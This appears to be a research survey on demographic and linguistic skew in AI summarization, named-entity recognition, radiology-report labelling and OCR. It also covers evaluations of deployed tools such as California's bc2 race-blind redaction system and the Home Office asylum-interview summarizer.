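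Claude's gap was smaller, but in every order its summaries were still most similar to the white English tweets and least similar to the African American English ones. This may reflect style more than content. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models it tested favoured standard English continuations, even after text in African American English. A summary in standard English will resemble standard English tweets more closely even if it covers everyone's points, and a similarity score doesn't separate differences in style from differences in content.

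Newer measures assess how well a summary covers what people said, so a single sentence can represent many similar posts. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) introduced two of them. Equal Coverage measures how evenly each summary covers the groups. If the bus summary covered 80% of the standard English replies and 50% of the dialect ones, the average across all replies would be 68%. The two groups would be 12 points above and 18 points below that, and the score would be the average of those gaps, 0.15, where zero is perfectly even. Coverage Parity measures whether the same group is covered better across many summaries. A tool that favours a different group each time does badly on Equal Coverage but can do well on Coverage Parity.

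Most of the thirteen language models tested on news, tweets and reviews over-represented some groups. Larger models were fairer in the Llama 2, Claude 3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 families, but not consistently in the GPT and Llama 3.1 families. The groups were defined by ideology, stance or sentiment, so the test did not measure how the models treat dialects. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses the same two measures in a training method meant to make summaries fairer.

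AI summaries also seem to represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model tested was worse at representing the views that participants described as minority ones. We would expect a short summary to give rare views less space, so this is not necessarily an error, but it could still disadvantage a demographic group whose members raise a problem that few others have.

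### Debates in the European Parliament

Each speech in a debate has a named speaker, so researchers can check whether a summary reports what that person said. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, a period for which the Parliament had published official translations. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 summarized each debate in English, once from the original languages and once from the English translation.

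Another model, Qwen3, then extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker. The researchers scored how closely this matched the original speech. Three people checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The researchers also had the model summarize in stages. It summarized each speech separately, combined the results by theme and then wrote the final summary. The table shows the scores implied by the study's published regression results, where a higher score means a closer match.

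| Model | One step: first speaker | Middle | Last | In stages: first speaker | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

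GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly when summarizing in one step, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 omitted many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order. Summarizing in stages did reduce it, but with the Claude models part of the improvement came from representing the first speakers less well.

Speaking order can produce demographic skew if one group tends to speak in the middle, even though the order itself is not a demographic trait. At a council meeting where officials open and close the discussion, the AI would handle the residents' remarks worst.

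The summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully. The researchers expected this gap to disappear when the models read the official English translations, but it remained, so the models' difficulty with those languages is less likely to be the main cause. The Parliament often translated through a third language, which may have lost details. The scoring method also had to compare English text with speeches in the original language, and it may work less well for languages with little training data.

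The Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully. So did Phi-4 when it worked in stages, but its one-step summaries left out too many people for a party difference to show. The gap arose mainly because the models left out more of what other parties said, not because they misreported it. The researchers adjusted for when each person spoke but not for what they said. If left-of-centre speakers made more specific proposals, for example, an even-handed summarizer might also give them more space.

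### English from outside the United States and Britain

Most tools for finding names in English text were trained on American or British writing. *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (Shan, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on 1,075 news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. The table gives F1 scores for people, places, organizations and other named things. The "usual test" column shows each tool's score on the type of text it was trained on.

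| Tool | Usual test | All worldwide articles | Asia | Africa | Middle East | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (large) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Stanza with RoBERTa | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| spaCy (transformer) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CoreNLP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| spaCy (small) | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

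All the tools did worst on the Indigenous articles. Shan and colleagues also single out Africa as a weak area, but every tool in the table scored at least slightly higher on African articles than on Middle Eastern ones.

CoreNLP's F1 score fell more for organizations (from 0.86 to 0.59) than for people (from 0.94 to 0.76). The structure of some people's names also caused errors. A Stanza model split the name of the South Korean president Yoon Suk-yeol, labelling "Yoon" and "yeol" as two separate people and missing "Suk".

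Regional English explains only part of the drop. When Shan and colleagues trained Stanza only on the worldwide articles, it scored 0.90 on articles of that kind but 0.76 on the standard British test. A tool can thus lose accuracy when moved from either collection to the other, partly because the two contain different names and may apply the labels differently. The gap between Asian and Indigenous articles is better evidence of a regional difference, because those articles come from the same collection and follow the same labelling rules.

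The researchers also tested whether the tools were simply out of date. Adding news from 2020 to Stanza's original training data raised its worldwide score only from 0.83 to 0.85, while adding the worldwide training articles raised it to 0.90. Where the added text came from mattered more than how much there was. For the Asian articles, adding training text from Asia helped more than adding about twice as much from the other four regions. The model trained on both collections still scored 0.92 on the British test, so better coverage of other regions barely lowered its score there.

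No one appears to have repeated this test with large language models. The closest follow-up, *OpenNER 1.0* (Palen-Michel, Pickering and colleagues, 2024), brought together 36 sets of labelled text in 52 languages and tested two large language models alongside three smaller multilingual ones. It found that no model was best in every language and concluded that large language models still needed significant work on this task. But it compared different languages, so its results don't show whether a model that does well on British English also does well on English from Ghana or Fiji.

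### Radiology reports and older patients

Hospitals and researchers use software to turn written radiology reports into lists of findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) tested four such tools on chest X-ray reports: GPT-4, the rule-based CheXpert, a deep-learning tool called RadReportAnnotator, and cTAKES, which combines rules and deep learning. One set of reports came from 692 patients chosen to balance age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the other from 3,665 patients at Indiana University. The researchers compared the tools' answers with three radiologists' labels for 14 conditions.

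The tools' overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but error rates differed by age. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates for patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. GPT-4's error rate was highest for patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. These figures aren't a fair basis for ranking the tools, because the researchers scored GPT-4 on only 7,336 of the 9,688 possible labels for the balanced set and RadReportAnnotator on only 3,114.

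Older patients tend to have more illnesses, which makes their reports harder to label. Suppose a tool checks each report for 14 conditions, and gets 20% of the conditions mentioned wrong and 2% of those not mentioned. If a younger patient's report mentions one condition, the expected error rate is 3.3%. If an older patient's mentions five, it is 8.4%. The tool follows the same rules for both patients, but makes more than twice as many errors for the older one.

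*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) raises the same possibility. Its researchers examined 1,200 reports that CheXpert had labelled as showing no abnormality, and warned that older patients' other illnesses may make labelling harder for people as well as software. Developers use these labels to train systems that read the X-rays themselves, so an image model could learn to miss disease in older patients because the labelling tool had missed it in their reports.

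### Finding a gap and finding its cause

Changing the age in a radiology report would probably not have revealed this gap. If the tool ignores age but makes more mistakes on complicated reports, it will give the same answer whether the report gives the patient's age as 45 or 85. Comparing real reports shows that older patients get worse results, but a swap test, like Rickman's on care notes, is needed to show whether the tool responds to their age.

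Combining the methods can explain an error in real text. A Stanza model labelled Garma, a festival of Indigenous Australians, as a place. When Shan and colleagues replaced the word with "Thanksgiving", the model labelled it correctly. The rest of the sentence was therefore clear enough, and the unfamiliar name must have contributed to the mistake.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They compared texts in African American Language with versions of the same texts in mainstream white English, including some that people had written. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower on average for the African American Language versions. The same approach would suit summarization. If residents wrote the same complaint about the buses in both dialects, any consistent difference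 in what the summaries included would be hard to attribute to the complaint's content.

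## Reading scanned pages: OCR errors by script, language and source

Nearly all the tests described so far, including the comparison of privacy tools in 25 languages, used typed text. On scanned files, OCR errors would add to the errors those tests found.

### Misread letters and invented words

Older OCR engines work in stages. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) describes these stages in Tesseract, a free engine that many archives use. Tesseract turns the image into pure black and white, divides the page into smaller regions and then classifies the characters. Its mistakes usually resemble the shapes on the page.

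A vision-language model, such as Google's Gemini, encodes the image and then writes out the text one token at a time. Each token depends on both the image and the words already written, so where the image is unclear, the model can fill in a likely word based on the patterns of the language. The word is often right, but when it is wrong, it still looks plausible. An older OCR engine might turn "Mrs Adeyemi" into "Mrs Adeyerni", which a social worker would probably notice, whereas a vision-language model might write "Mrs Adams", with nothing in the text to suggest a mistake.

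*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned versions of TrOCR, a model built for OCR, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on about 10,000 lines of English print from the eighteenth century onward. Qwen made fewer errors, with a character error rate of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05%, but it was more likely to replace a difficult word with a plausible one. It turned "Rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced" and the "Groans of the Britains" into the "Gentleman of the Britains". It also modernized spelling, changing "Antient history" to "Ancient history".

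TrOCR stayed closer to the printed shapes, turning "see Lords" into "see hards", although its errors tended to continue for longer once it lost track of its position in the text. The two models differ in degree, because TrOCR also generates text and a substantial share of both models' errors were real words, which a spellchecker would not flag. The study did not measure errors in names separately, but a model that regularizes unusual spellings clearly risks altering uncommon surnames.

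Some models err in the other direction. Beyene and Dancy cite a study of GPT-4o on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Russian manuscripts, in which 59% of the errors involved inserting letters from the wrong period.

### Latin and 157 other scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2026) tested OCR on 158 of the 172 scripts in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. It used 16,375 real sentences and words, with 4,000 in Latin script and no more than 100 in most others, rendered as images in fonts from Google's public collection. Each had a clean version on a white background and a degraded version that imitated an old document, with textured paper, worn ink, distortion and low resolution.

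Twelve open-weight models, plus Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1, transcribed the images. The main score is the share of sentences with a character error rate of 5% or less. The middle column of the table covers Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Greek, Hebrew and Thai. Each script counts equally within its column.

| Model | Latin | Nine well-supported scripts | 148 other scripts |
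|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 87.6% | 60.0% | 2.3% |

A buyer who tested only Latin script would see no difference between Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-OCR, although one is more than twice as accurate as the other on the next nine scripts.

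The last column is harder to interpret because it combines scripts that tens of millions of people use, such as Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, with dead ones such as Linear B, from Bronze Age Greece. A model that read 11 of the 148 scripts perfectly and the rest not at all would score 7.4%, so Gemini's 7.7% is compatible with reading several living scripts well. The models did better on Tamil, in the bottom group, than on Hebrew, in the middle one. Still, Kargaran and colleagues found that even the strongest models failed beyond about thirty scripts. Neither commercial model tested is among the best available in December 2026, and newer ones may do better.

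When a model couldn't read a script, it usually produced text anyway. Averaged over all scripts and models, 68.4% of outputs were in the wrong script, 13.1% were meaningless strings and only 6.0% were blank. A model might transcribe Gujarati in Devanagari, or Thaana, the script of the Maldives, in Arabic. Gemini left 0.5% of its outputs blank, compared with 42.1% for dots.ocr. The two have the same score for rare scripts, but dots.ocr would be safer in an office, because staff who see a blank page know that someone needs to read the original.

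The models had not simply mistaken one script for another. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 which language and script each image contained and listed the exact characters in it, accuracy didn't change for 125 of the 149 scripts in this test. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points. Chinese characters were the main exception, with a gain of more than 20 points.

Accuracy can also differ between languages that share a script. It varied widely among languages written in Arabic script, and models often confused the Icelandic letter "þ" with "p".

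These were single lines of computer-printed text, and real pages are harder. On the degraded images in Latin script, GPT-4.1's score fell by 13.8% and olmOCR-2's by 19.7%. Scores generally fell more for the nine well-supported scripts.

### Historical print and handwriting

In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 99,491 real pages with human transcriptions, dating from the third century BC to the twentieth century. The pages cover 46 language clusters, each of which groups a language with its older forms. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, also called CHURRO, on most of the pages, then tested it against other systems in 29 of the clusters, using 30 pages for each combination of language and page type.

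The score is 100 when the output matches the correct transcript exactly. It falls as more character edits are needed to make the two match, relative to the length of the longer text. The table shows the six clusters with the most useful contrasts among those tested on both print and handwriting, along with the averages over all clusters.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro, print | Gemini 2.5 Pro, handwriting | CHURRO, print | CHURRO, handwriting |
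|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 97.9 | 78.6 | 95.7 | 83.8 |
| English | 93.3 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Sanskrit | 89.7 | 15.8 | 93.1 | 21.5 |
| German | 76.9 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 61.7 | 18.0 | 74.1 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 6.6 | 74.6 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| All clusters | 80.9 | 63.6 | 82.3 | 70.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the commercial models tested. GPT-5 averaged 60.7 on print and 30.4 on handwriting.

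Gemini scored slightly higher on printed Bangla (94.5) than on printed English, and higher on handwritten Arabic (87.0) than on handwritten English. It scored only 45.9 on handwritten Portuguese, which uses the Latin alphabet. The kind of page also matters a lot. Many of the printed Chinese images were two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregularly shaped articles, and every system failed on them. With 30 pages per language, one difficult collection can determine a language's score.

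Training closed some of the gaps. CHURRO scored 67.4 on handwritten Greek, compared with 4.8 for the model it was built on. The score for handwritten Turkish rose from 26.7 to 69.1. People had been able to read and transcribe these pages, and the original model had mostly lacked training on similar ones. Scores for handwritten Khmer and Sanskrit remained below 30 even after training. The collection contains no languages native to Africa, so it offers no evidence about records in Yoruba or Amharic.

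Semnani and colleagues also examined 50 transcripts from the original model and found major fabrications in 36% of them. When the model couldn't read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, it wrote "This is a letter" in Dutch. CHURRO's transcripts of the same sample had no major fabrications, but smaller mistakes in names remained. One model read "Suso" as "Süss".

### A harder script or a worse page

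An older benchmark helps to separate the effect of the script from that of the page because its documents have the same content in every language. For *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Ignat, Maillard and colleagues (2022) used existing PDFs of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 60 languages and made new PDFs from Wikipedia sentences in the same languages. The table gives the average character error rate of Google's Vision system at the time.

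| Scripts | New PDFs | Existing PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Cyrillic | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| North Indian | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| South Indian | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| Arabic and Perso-Arabic | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Armenian, Ethiopic, Georgian, Greek, Hebrew | 1.9% | 20.9% |

Google's system read South Indian scripts almost perfectly on fresh pages, so most of its errors on the existing files probably came from the pages rather than the scripts. Arabic and Perso-Arabic scripts had high error rates on both kinds of file, which suggests that the script or its fonts caused the errors. When Ignat and colleagues made new PDFs of the Declaration itself, using the same words, Google's average error rate over all 60 languages fell from 8.5% to 1.4%. Each language had only one existing PDF, though, so a single poor file could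 distort the figure for a small group of scripts.

Hegghammer (2021), in *OCR with Tesseract, Amazon Textract, and Google Document AI*, found higher error rates in Arabic than in English, a gap that page quality cannot explain. On scans with no added damage, Google's Document AI got 1.3% of words wrong in English and 7.5% in Arabic, while Tesseract got 2.4% and 15.3% wrong. The English pages came from books printed between 1853 and 1920 in several typefaces, and the Arabic pages were fresh printouts of Wikipedia articles in one common font. The Arabic pages should have been easier to read, so the true gap was probably larger.

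Neither kind of gap is automatically a demographic skew, which concerns groups of people. Failure to read Linear B inconveniences scholars, but no community depends on Linear B for its records. But suppose two families send Mrs Adeyemi's council printed birth certificates, one in English and one in Amharic, and a clerk scans both on the same machine. If OCR garbles only the Amharic certificate, Amharic speakers get worse service on the same task, which is a demographic skew. The script itself is legible, since an Amharic reader would have no trouble with it.

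If the Amharic certificate is a creased photocopy, the fair comparison is an English certificate in the same condition. If OCR fails on both, a better copy would help the family more than training the system on more Amharic. Poor copies could still produce a skew if, for example, refugees often have to leave their originals behind.

### Typeface, scan quality and microfilm

OCR error rates can vary widely within one language depending on the source of the scan. Hegghammer made 44 versions of every page by adding damage such as blur, faint ink, speckle and stains, separately and in pairs. Speckle on a colour scan raised Tesseract's word error rate in English from 2.6% to 70.2%, but left Document AI's at 1.3%. Document AI got 3.8% of words wrong on blurred colour scans and 51.7% wrong on blurred scans in pure black and white, some of which had become illegible. An archive that scanned in black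 and white to save storage space may therefore have made its blurred pages unreadable for later software.

In the comparison by Vesalainen and colleagues, which used real books, error rates were also lower on colour scans than on black-and-white ones. Qwen's character error rate was 0.50% on colour and 0.77% on black-and-white, and TrOCR's was 0.82% and 1.46%. The two kinds of scan came from different collections, so differences between the books may explain part of the gap.

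They also found more errors on short lines than on long ones. Qwen got 9.2% of words wrong on short lines and 2.3% on long ones, presumably because a short line gives less context for working out a doubtful letter. A name alone in a box on a form is also a short line, so if the pattern found in books holds for forms, the details that matter most for identifying someone are among the hardest to read.

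Typeface can affect accuracy as much as damage to the page. Most German documents between 1800 and 1941 used blackletter, an angular type also called Gothic. Beyene and Dancy report that modern systems without special training have character error rates of 50% to 70% on this type. They also cite a project that cut errors on nineteenth-century Gothic type by 84% through training on similar material.

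Layout affects which parts of a publication become searchable. *OCR and its problems*, a guide to digitized newspapers, looks at the OCR software's own accuracy estimates for 290,000 pages, about 117,000 from microfilm and 173,000 from print. Front pages consistently scored lower than other pages, mostly because nineteenth-century newspapers filled them with advertisements in varied formats. People who appeared mainly in advertisements and notices would therefore be harder to find than people in the news columns.

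Auddy's *Mining Verbal Data from Early Bengali Newspapers and Magazines* shows how much OCR results can vary within one language. Google Drive's OCR gave satisfactory results on a single-column periodical from 1821. It recognized characters in a dense four-column newspaper but could not follow the columns. It extracted no characters from an 1851 periodical that had been handwritten and then lithographed. The Internet Archive held images of about 30,000 Bengali volumes but offered no text files for them, because its OCR software did not support the language. Gemini's high score on printed Bangla in the 2025 test suggests that support has since improved, though that test used different pages.

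In Mrs Adeyemi's case, the few lines that the social worker added by hand are the most likely to be misread. In tests by Semnani and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored more than ten points lower on handwritten English than on printed English. If the handwritten lines record her second fall, a search that works well on the typed notes may still miss it.

### Newspapers of minority communities

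No published test appears to compare OCR error rates in a minority community's newspapers with those in other newspapers of the same period and condition. There are only descriptions of individual failures and evidence that developers seldom test on such material.

Beyene and Dancy found that Black American newspapers rarely appeared in the training data of 13 OCR and document-analysis systems or in seven benchmarks. At least five of the systems were trained on a collection of mainly twentieth-century business papers that tobacco companies disclosed in litigation.

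They then ran three systems on one page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837. Tesseract read straight across the columns and mixed poetry with civic reports. Surya, a newer system that analyses layout, produced repeated strings of characters. The vision-language model olmOCR 2 replaced some of the printed text with more likely words. The test used only one page, with no correct transcript and no other newspaper for comparison, so it cannot show that OCR makes more errors on Black newspapers. A white-owned newspaper with the same type and columns might have caused the same errors.

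An earlier study, *Layout-Aware OCR in Black Digital Archives* (Beyene and Dancy, 2025), used a larger sample of 400 pages from ten Black newspapers published between 1827 and 1859. It had no correct transcripts, so it measured the share of output words that appeared in an English dictionary. That share averaged 0.555 when Tesseract read whole pages and 0.491 when Tesseract read regions that other models had marked out. These figures are not accuracy rates, because the measure penalizes correctly read surnames and old spellings that are missing from the dictionary, and it would give a high score to a model that invented fluent English.

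Differences in scanning date complicate any future comparison of OCR quality between communities' newspapers. The Library of Congress (2025) is rerunning OCR on some of the newspapers it digitized in the early years of Chronicling America, its collection of more than 23 million pages, because the technology has improved. Newspapers added to the collection later may have better text than those added early, regardless of which community published them.

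Many immigrant newspapers were digitized late. *Digital Migrations* (Schlaack and Oates, 2018) describes a University of Illinois project, funded in 2016, to digitize Polish, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Czech newspapers from Chicago. New staff had difficulty because they did not know the languages well, which also makes it harder to notice OCR errors.

The Islam West Africa Collection (IWAC), a digital archive, has relied on staff to deal with poor scans. IWAC's *Optical character recognition (OCR)* explains that they crop newspaper articles by hand because standard layout tools do not suit the newspapers, and physical damage makes the problem worse. Staff also checked all the extracted text at first, but this became harder to sustain as the collection grew. Careful checking can remove a skew, but archives with less money will do less of it.

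### How OCR errors affect later steps

OCR errors harm some tasks more than others. Hegghammer ran several kinds of text analysis on the 132 versions of the English pages that his three OCR engines produced. For name recognition, he compared the names spaCy's small model found in each version with those it found in the correct text. His fitted line gives an F1 score of about 0.68 when 10% of words are wrong and 0.59 when 20% are.

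OCR errors did much less harm to sorting pages by the book they came from than to name recognition. With one common method, the fitted accuracy was still about 0.95 when 10% of words were wrong, although it dropped sharply once errors passed about 20%. A page contains many clues to its subject, so sorting fails only when OCR spoils a lot of them, but a name may appear only once. The scoring also explains part of the fall in name recognition, because it counted a misspelled name as a miss even if spaCy had recognized it as a name. That is reasonable for a search or a database, since someone looking for "Adeyemi" won't find "Adeyerni".

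Small gaps at successive steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a council scans its files, extracts the names from them and then summarizes them, with these invented success rates for two groups of clients.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| OCR reads the name correctly | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Extraction finds the name | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| The summary keeps the name | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The name survives all three steps | 0.86 | 0.69 |

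The last row is the product of the three above it. The council loses 14% of the names in group A and 31% of those in group B, even though a test of the summarizer alone would show no skew. Improving extraction for group B to group A's level would raise group B's survival rate to 0.79. Doing the same for OCR would raise it only to 0.75, so extraction is the better place to start.

The OCR figures here are the share of whole names read correctly, which is lower than the share of characters read correctly. If a system reads each character correctly 98% of the time, and errors fall at random, it gets all seven letters of "Adeyemi" right 87% of the time.

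Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a name that fails at one step is no more likely than any other to fail at the next. That is doubtful, because an unusual surname might be hard for all three systems. When the same names fail repeatedly, fewer names are lost in total. With the rates in the table, survival in group B could range from 0.65, if no name fails twice, to 0.85, if the failures overlap as much as possible. The range for group A is 0.85 to 0.90. The gap between the groups could therefore be from zero to 0.25.

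The gap could be even wider if the council measured extraction on clean text, because OCR errors in the surrounding words can cause extraction to miss a name that OCR read correctly. The council can avoid these assumptions by sampling names from the original pages and counting how many from each group reach the final summaries.

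## Document review in use: police reports, asylum files, care notes and job applications

Prosecutors in California use AI to redact police reports, the UK Home Office has tried it on asylum interviews, and English councils use it to write up care assessments. The published evaluations of the California and Home Office systems give error rates but don't break them down by race, type of name or language. Evidence on how retrieval systems treat different groups comes mainly from experiments on job applications, where researchers can choose the applicants' names.

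### Race-blind charging in California

A 2022 California law requires every prosecutor's office to make an initial charging decision without knowing the race of the people involved, and then to conduct a final review. For the initial decision, the office must redact explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, descriptions of skin colour, and people's names from the narrative part of a police report before a prosecutor reads it.

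Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, evaluated bc2, an open-source redaction tool they developed. Of California's 58 counties, 29 said they used bc2 and 17 used something else. Five said they were not complying with the law, and seven did not reply.

The tool works in four steps:

1. Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence converts the report, which may be a scan, into text.
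2. GPT-4.1 picks out the passages of ordinary prose and leaves the form fields behind.
3. GPT-4.1 replaces race-related details with labels such as "[Victim 1]". It has to distinguish the name Will from the verb, and a black man from a black car.
4. The software compares the result with the original and tries again if the character error rate outside the labels exceeds 0.1.

In addition to what the law requires, the tool redacts addresses, neighbourhoods, shops and other locations, along with hair colour, hairstyle and eye colour.

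Seventeen offices supplied figures for 2025. They referred 164,058 cases to race-blind review with bc2 and completed 119,030 of the reviews, nearly half of them in Los Angeles.

### Missed redactions

To test the tool, Walia and colleagues filed 819 public records requests and obtained 4,879 police reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. The main error rates come from a smaller set of 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. The researchers left out narratives under 250 words, which often contain nothing to redact, and reports in which officials had already blacked out details.

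In 3.3% of narratives, bc2 left in at least one item that the law requires offices to remove. The figure rises to 6.7% if locations count too. This measure is strict because one missed name makes the whole narrative a failure. A tool that found 99% of names, with its misses falling at random, would fail on about 40% of narratives containing 50 names.

The table shows how often each tool missed at least one name.

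| Tool | Narratives with a missed name |
|---|---|
| bc1, the researchers' 2019 tool | 95.5% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL with GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, current version | 2.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours bc2. The researchers revised its instructions after studying its mistakes on these same reports, and they acknowledge that this may make its error rate look too low. The comparison also puts bc1 at a disadvantage, because bc1 needed customizing for each police department and the researchers did not do this for 88 of them.

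The revisions made a large difference. The first version of bc2 left some race-related detail in 30.0% of narratives. It often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male and didn't always handle text in other languages. The current version translates such text and labels it as translated, but the label still shows that someone used a language other than English, which is a clue to ethnicity.

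Reading every redacted narrative by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to search for missed items. One person then labelled a random sample of 103 reports, and the researchers used the differences between that person's labels and the model's to correct the model's count. For example, if the model flagged 6% of all narratives, but its rate in the sample was two percentage points higher than the human reviewer's, the corrected rate would be 4%.

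The method is sensible, but only 25 of the 103 reports in the human sample were long enough for the main test. At a miss rate of 3.3%, 25 reports would contain about one failure.

The rate is lower in prosecutors' own records. Walia and colleagues report that offices found incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. That figure appears to include all 93,091 cases referred in Los Angeles, which gave no reasons for its unsuccessful reviews. Leaving out Los Angeles raises the rate to 1.6%. Both figures exclude any misses that prosecutors didn't notice.

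There are no error rates by race, type of name or language. The closest figure is the number of reviews each office abandoned because of a missed redaction.

| Office | Cases referred | Abandoned because of a missed redaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa | 17,933 | 678 | 3.8% |
| Monterey | 9,119 | 297 | 3.3% |
| San Mateo | 5,000 | 78 | 1.6% |
| Santa Cruz | 9,741 | 12 | 0.1% |
| San Luis Obispo | 10,737 | 2 | 0.02% |

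Differences in record-keeping probably explain part of this range. San Luis Obispo recorded only three unsuccessful reviews of any kind in more than 10,000 cases, which is hard to believe when other offices abandoned hundreds because a prosecutor already knew about the case. Police departments also lay out their reports differently, so some counties' reports may be harder for bc2 to process.

Miss rates by race would be fairly easy to calculate, because the researchers had already extracted the arrested person's recorded race from 1,445 reports and asked GPT-5.5 to note whether each missed name belonged to a suspect, a victim, a police officer or someone else. Even equal miss rates would not guarantee equal protection. If bc2 misses the surname Smith, the prosecutor learns little about the person's race, but a missed first name such as Latisha would suggest that the person is Black.

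### Clues that remain after redaction

A report can suggest someone's race even if the tool removes everything it is supposed to. To measure this, Walia and colleagues had Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, read 1,445 unredacted reports and score how strongly each kind of detail, such as names, clothing or neighbourhood, suggested that the arrested person was or was not White. They then used these scores to predict the race recorded in the report. To imitate redaction, they dropped the scores for the details that a tool would remove.

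They measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that the predictions rank a randomly chosen non-White person as more likely to be non-White than a randomly chosen White person from the same county. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redaction required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
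| Only basic facts, such as the county and alleged offence | 0.529 |

A prosecutor will always know the basic facts, so the AUC in the last row is the practical minimum. The redaction required by law leaves the AUC 0.173 above that minimum. bc2's wider redaction narrows this gap by 0.075, which the paper reports as a 43.1% reduction.

That percentage applies to ideal redaction, because the predictions did not use bc2's actual output, which has occasional misses. It is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two AUCs (0.659 to 0.726 and 0.579 to 0.664) overlap slightly. Removing locations still likely helps, since many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. The researchers recommend that California add locations and a wider range of physical descriptions to its list.

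They would leave some clues in place. For instance, they think the prosecutor should usually see the exact words of a victim who speaks African American English, because rewriting a quotation could change the evidence.

Reviews failed most often because the prosecutor already knew about the case or had seen identifying information, which better redaction would not solve. The offices recorded 3,680 of these failures, compared with 1,138 caused by a missed redaction. The researchers have completed a randomized trial on whether race-blind review changes charging decisions, but their September 2026 paper does not include the results.

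### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarizes interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool uses a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. If the UK were in the EU, the draft guidelines on the AI Act would probably exempt the tool from the high-risk rules as long as its summaries stayed neutral.

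The pilot ran in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods in 2024. Officials logged 334 cases in the group that used summaries and 95 in a comparison group. The first group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. That was probably about 30 summaries, judging by the number of cases logged. The evaluation doesn't report the applicants' nationalities or languages, and it doesn't separate omissions from other errors.

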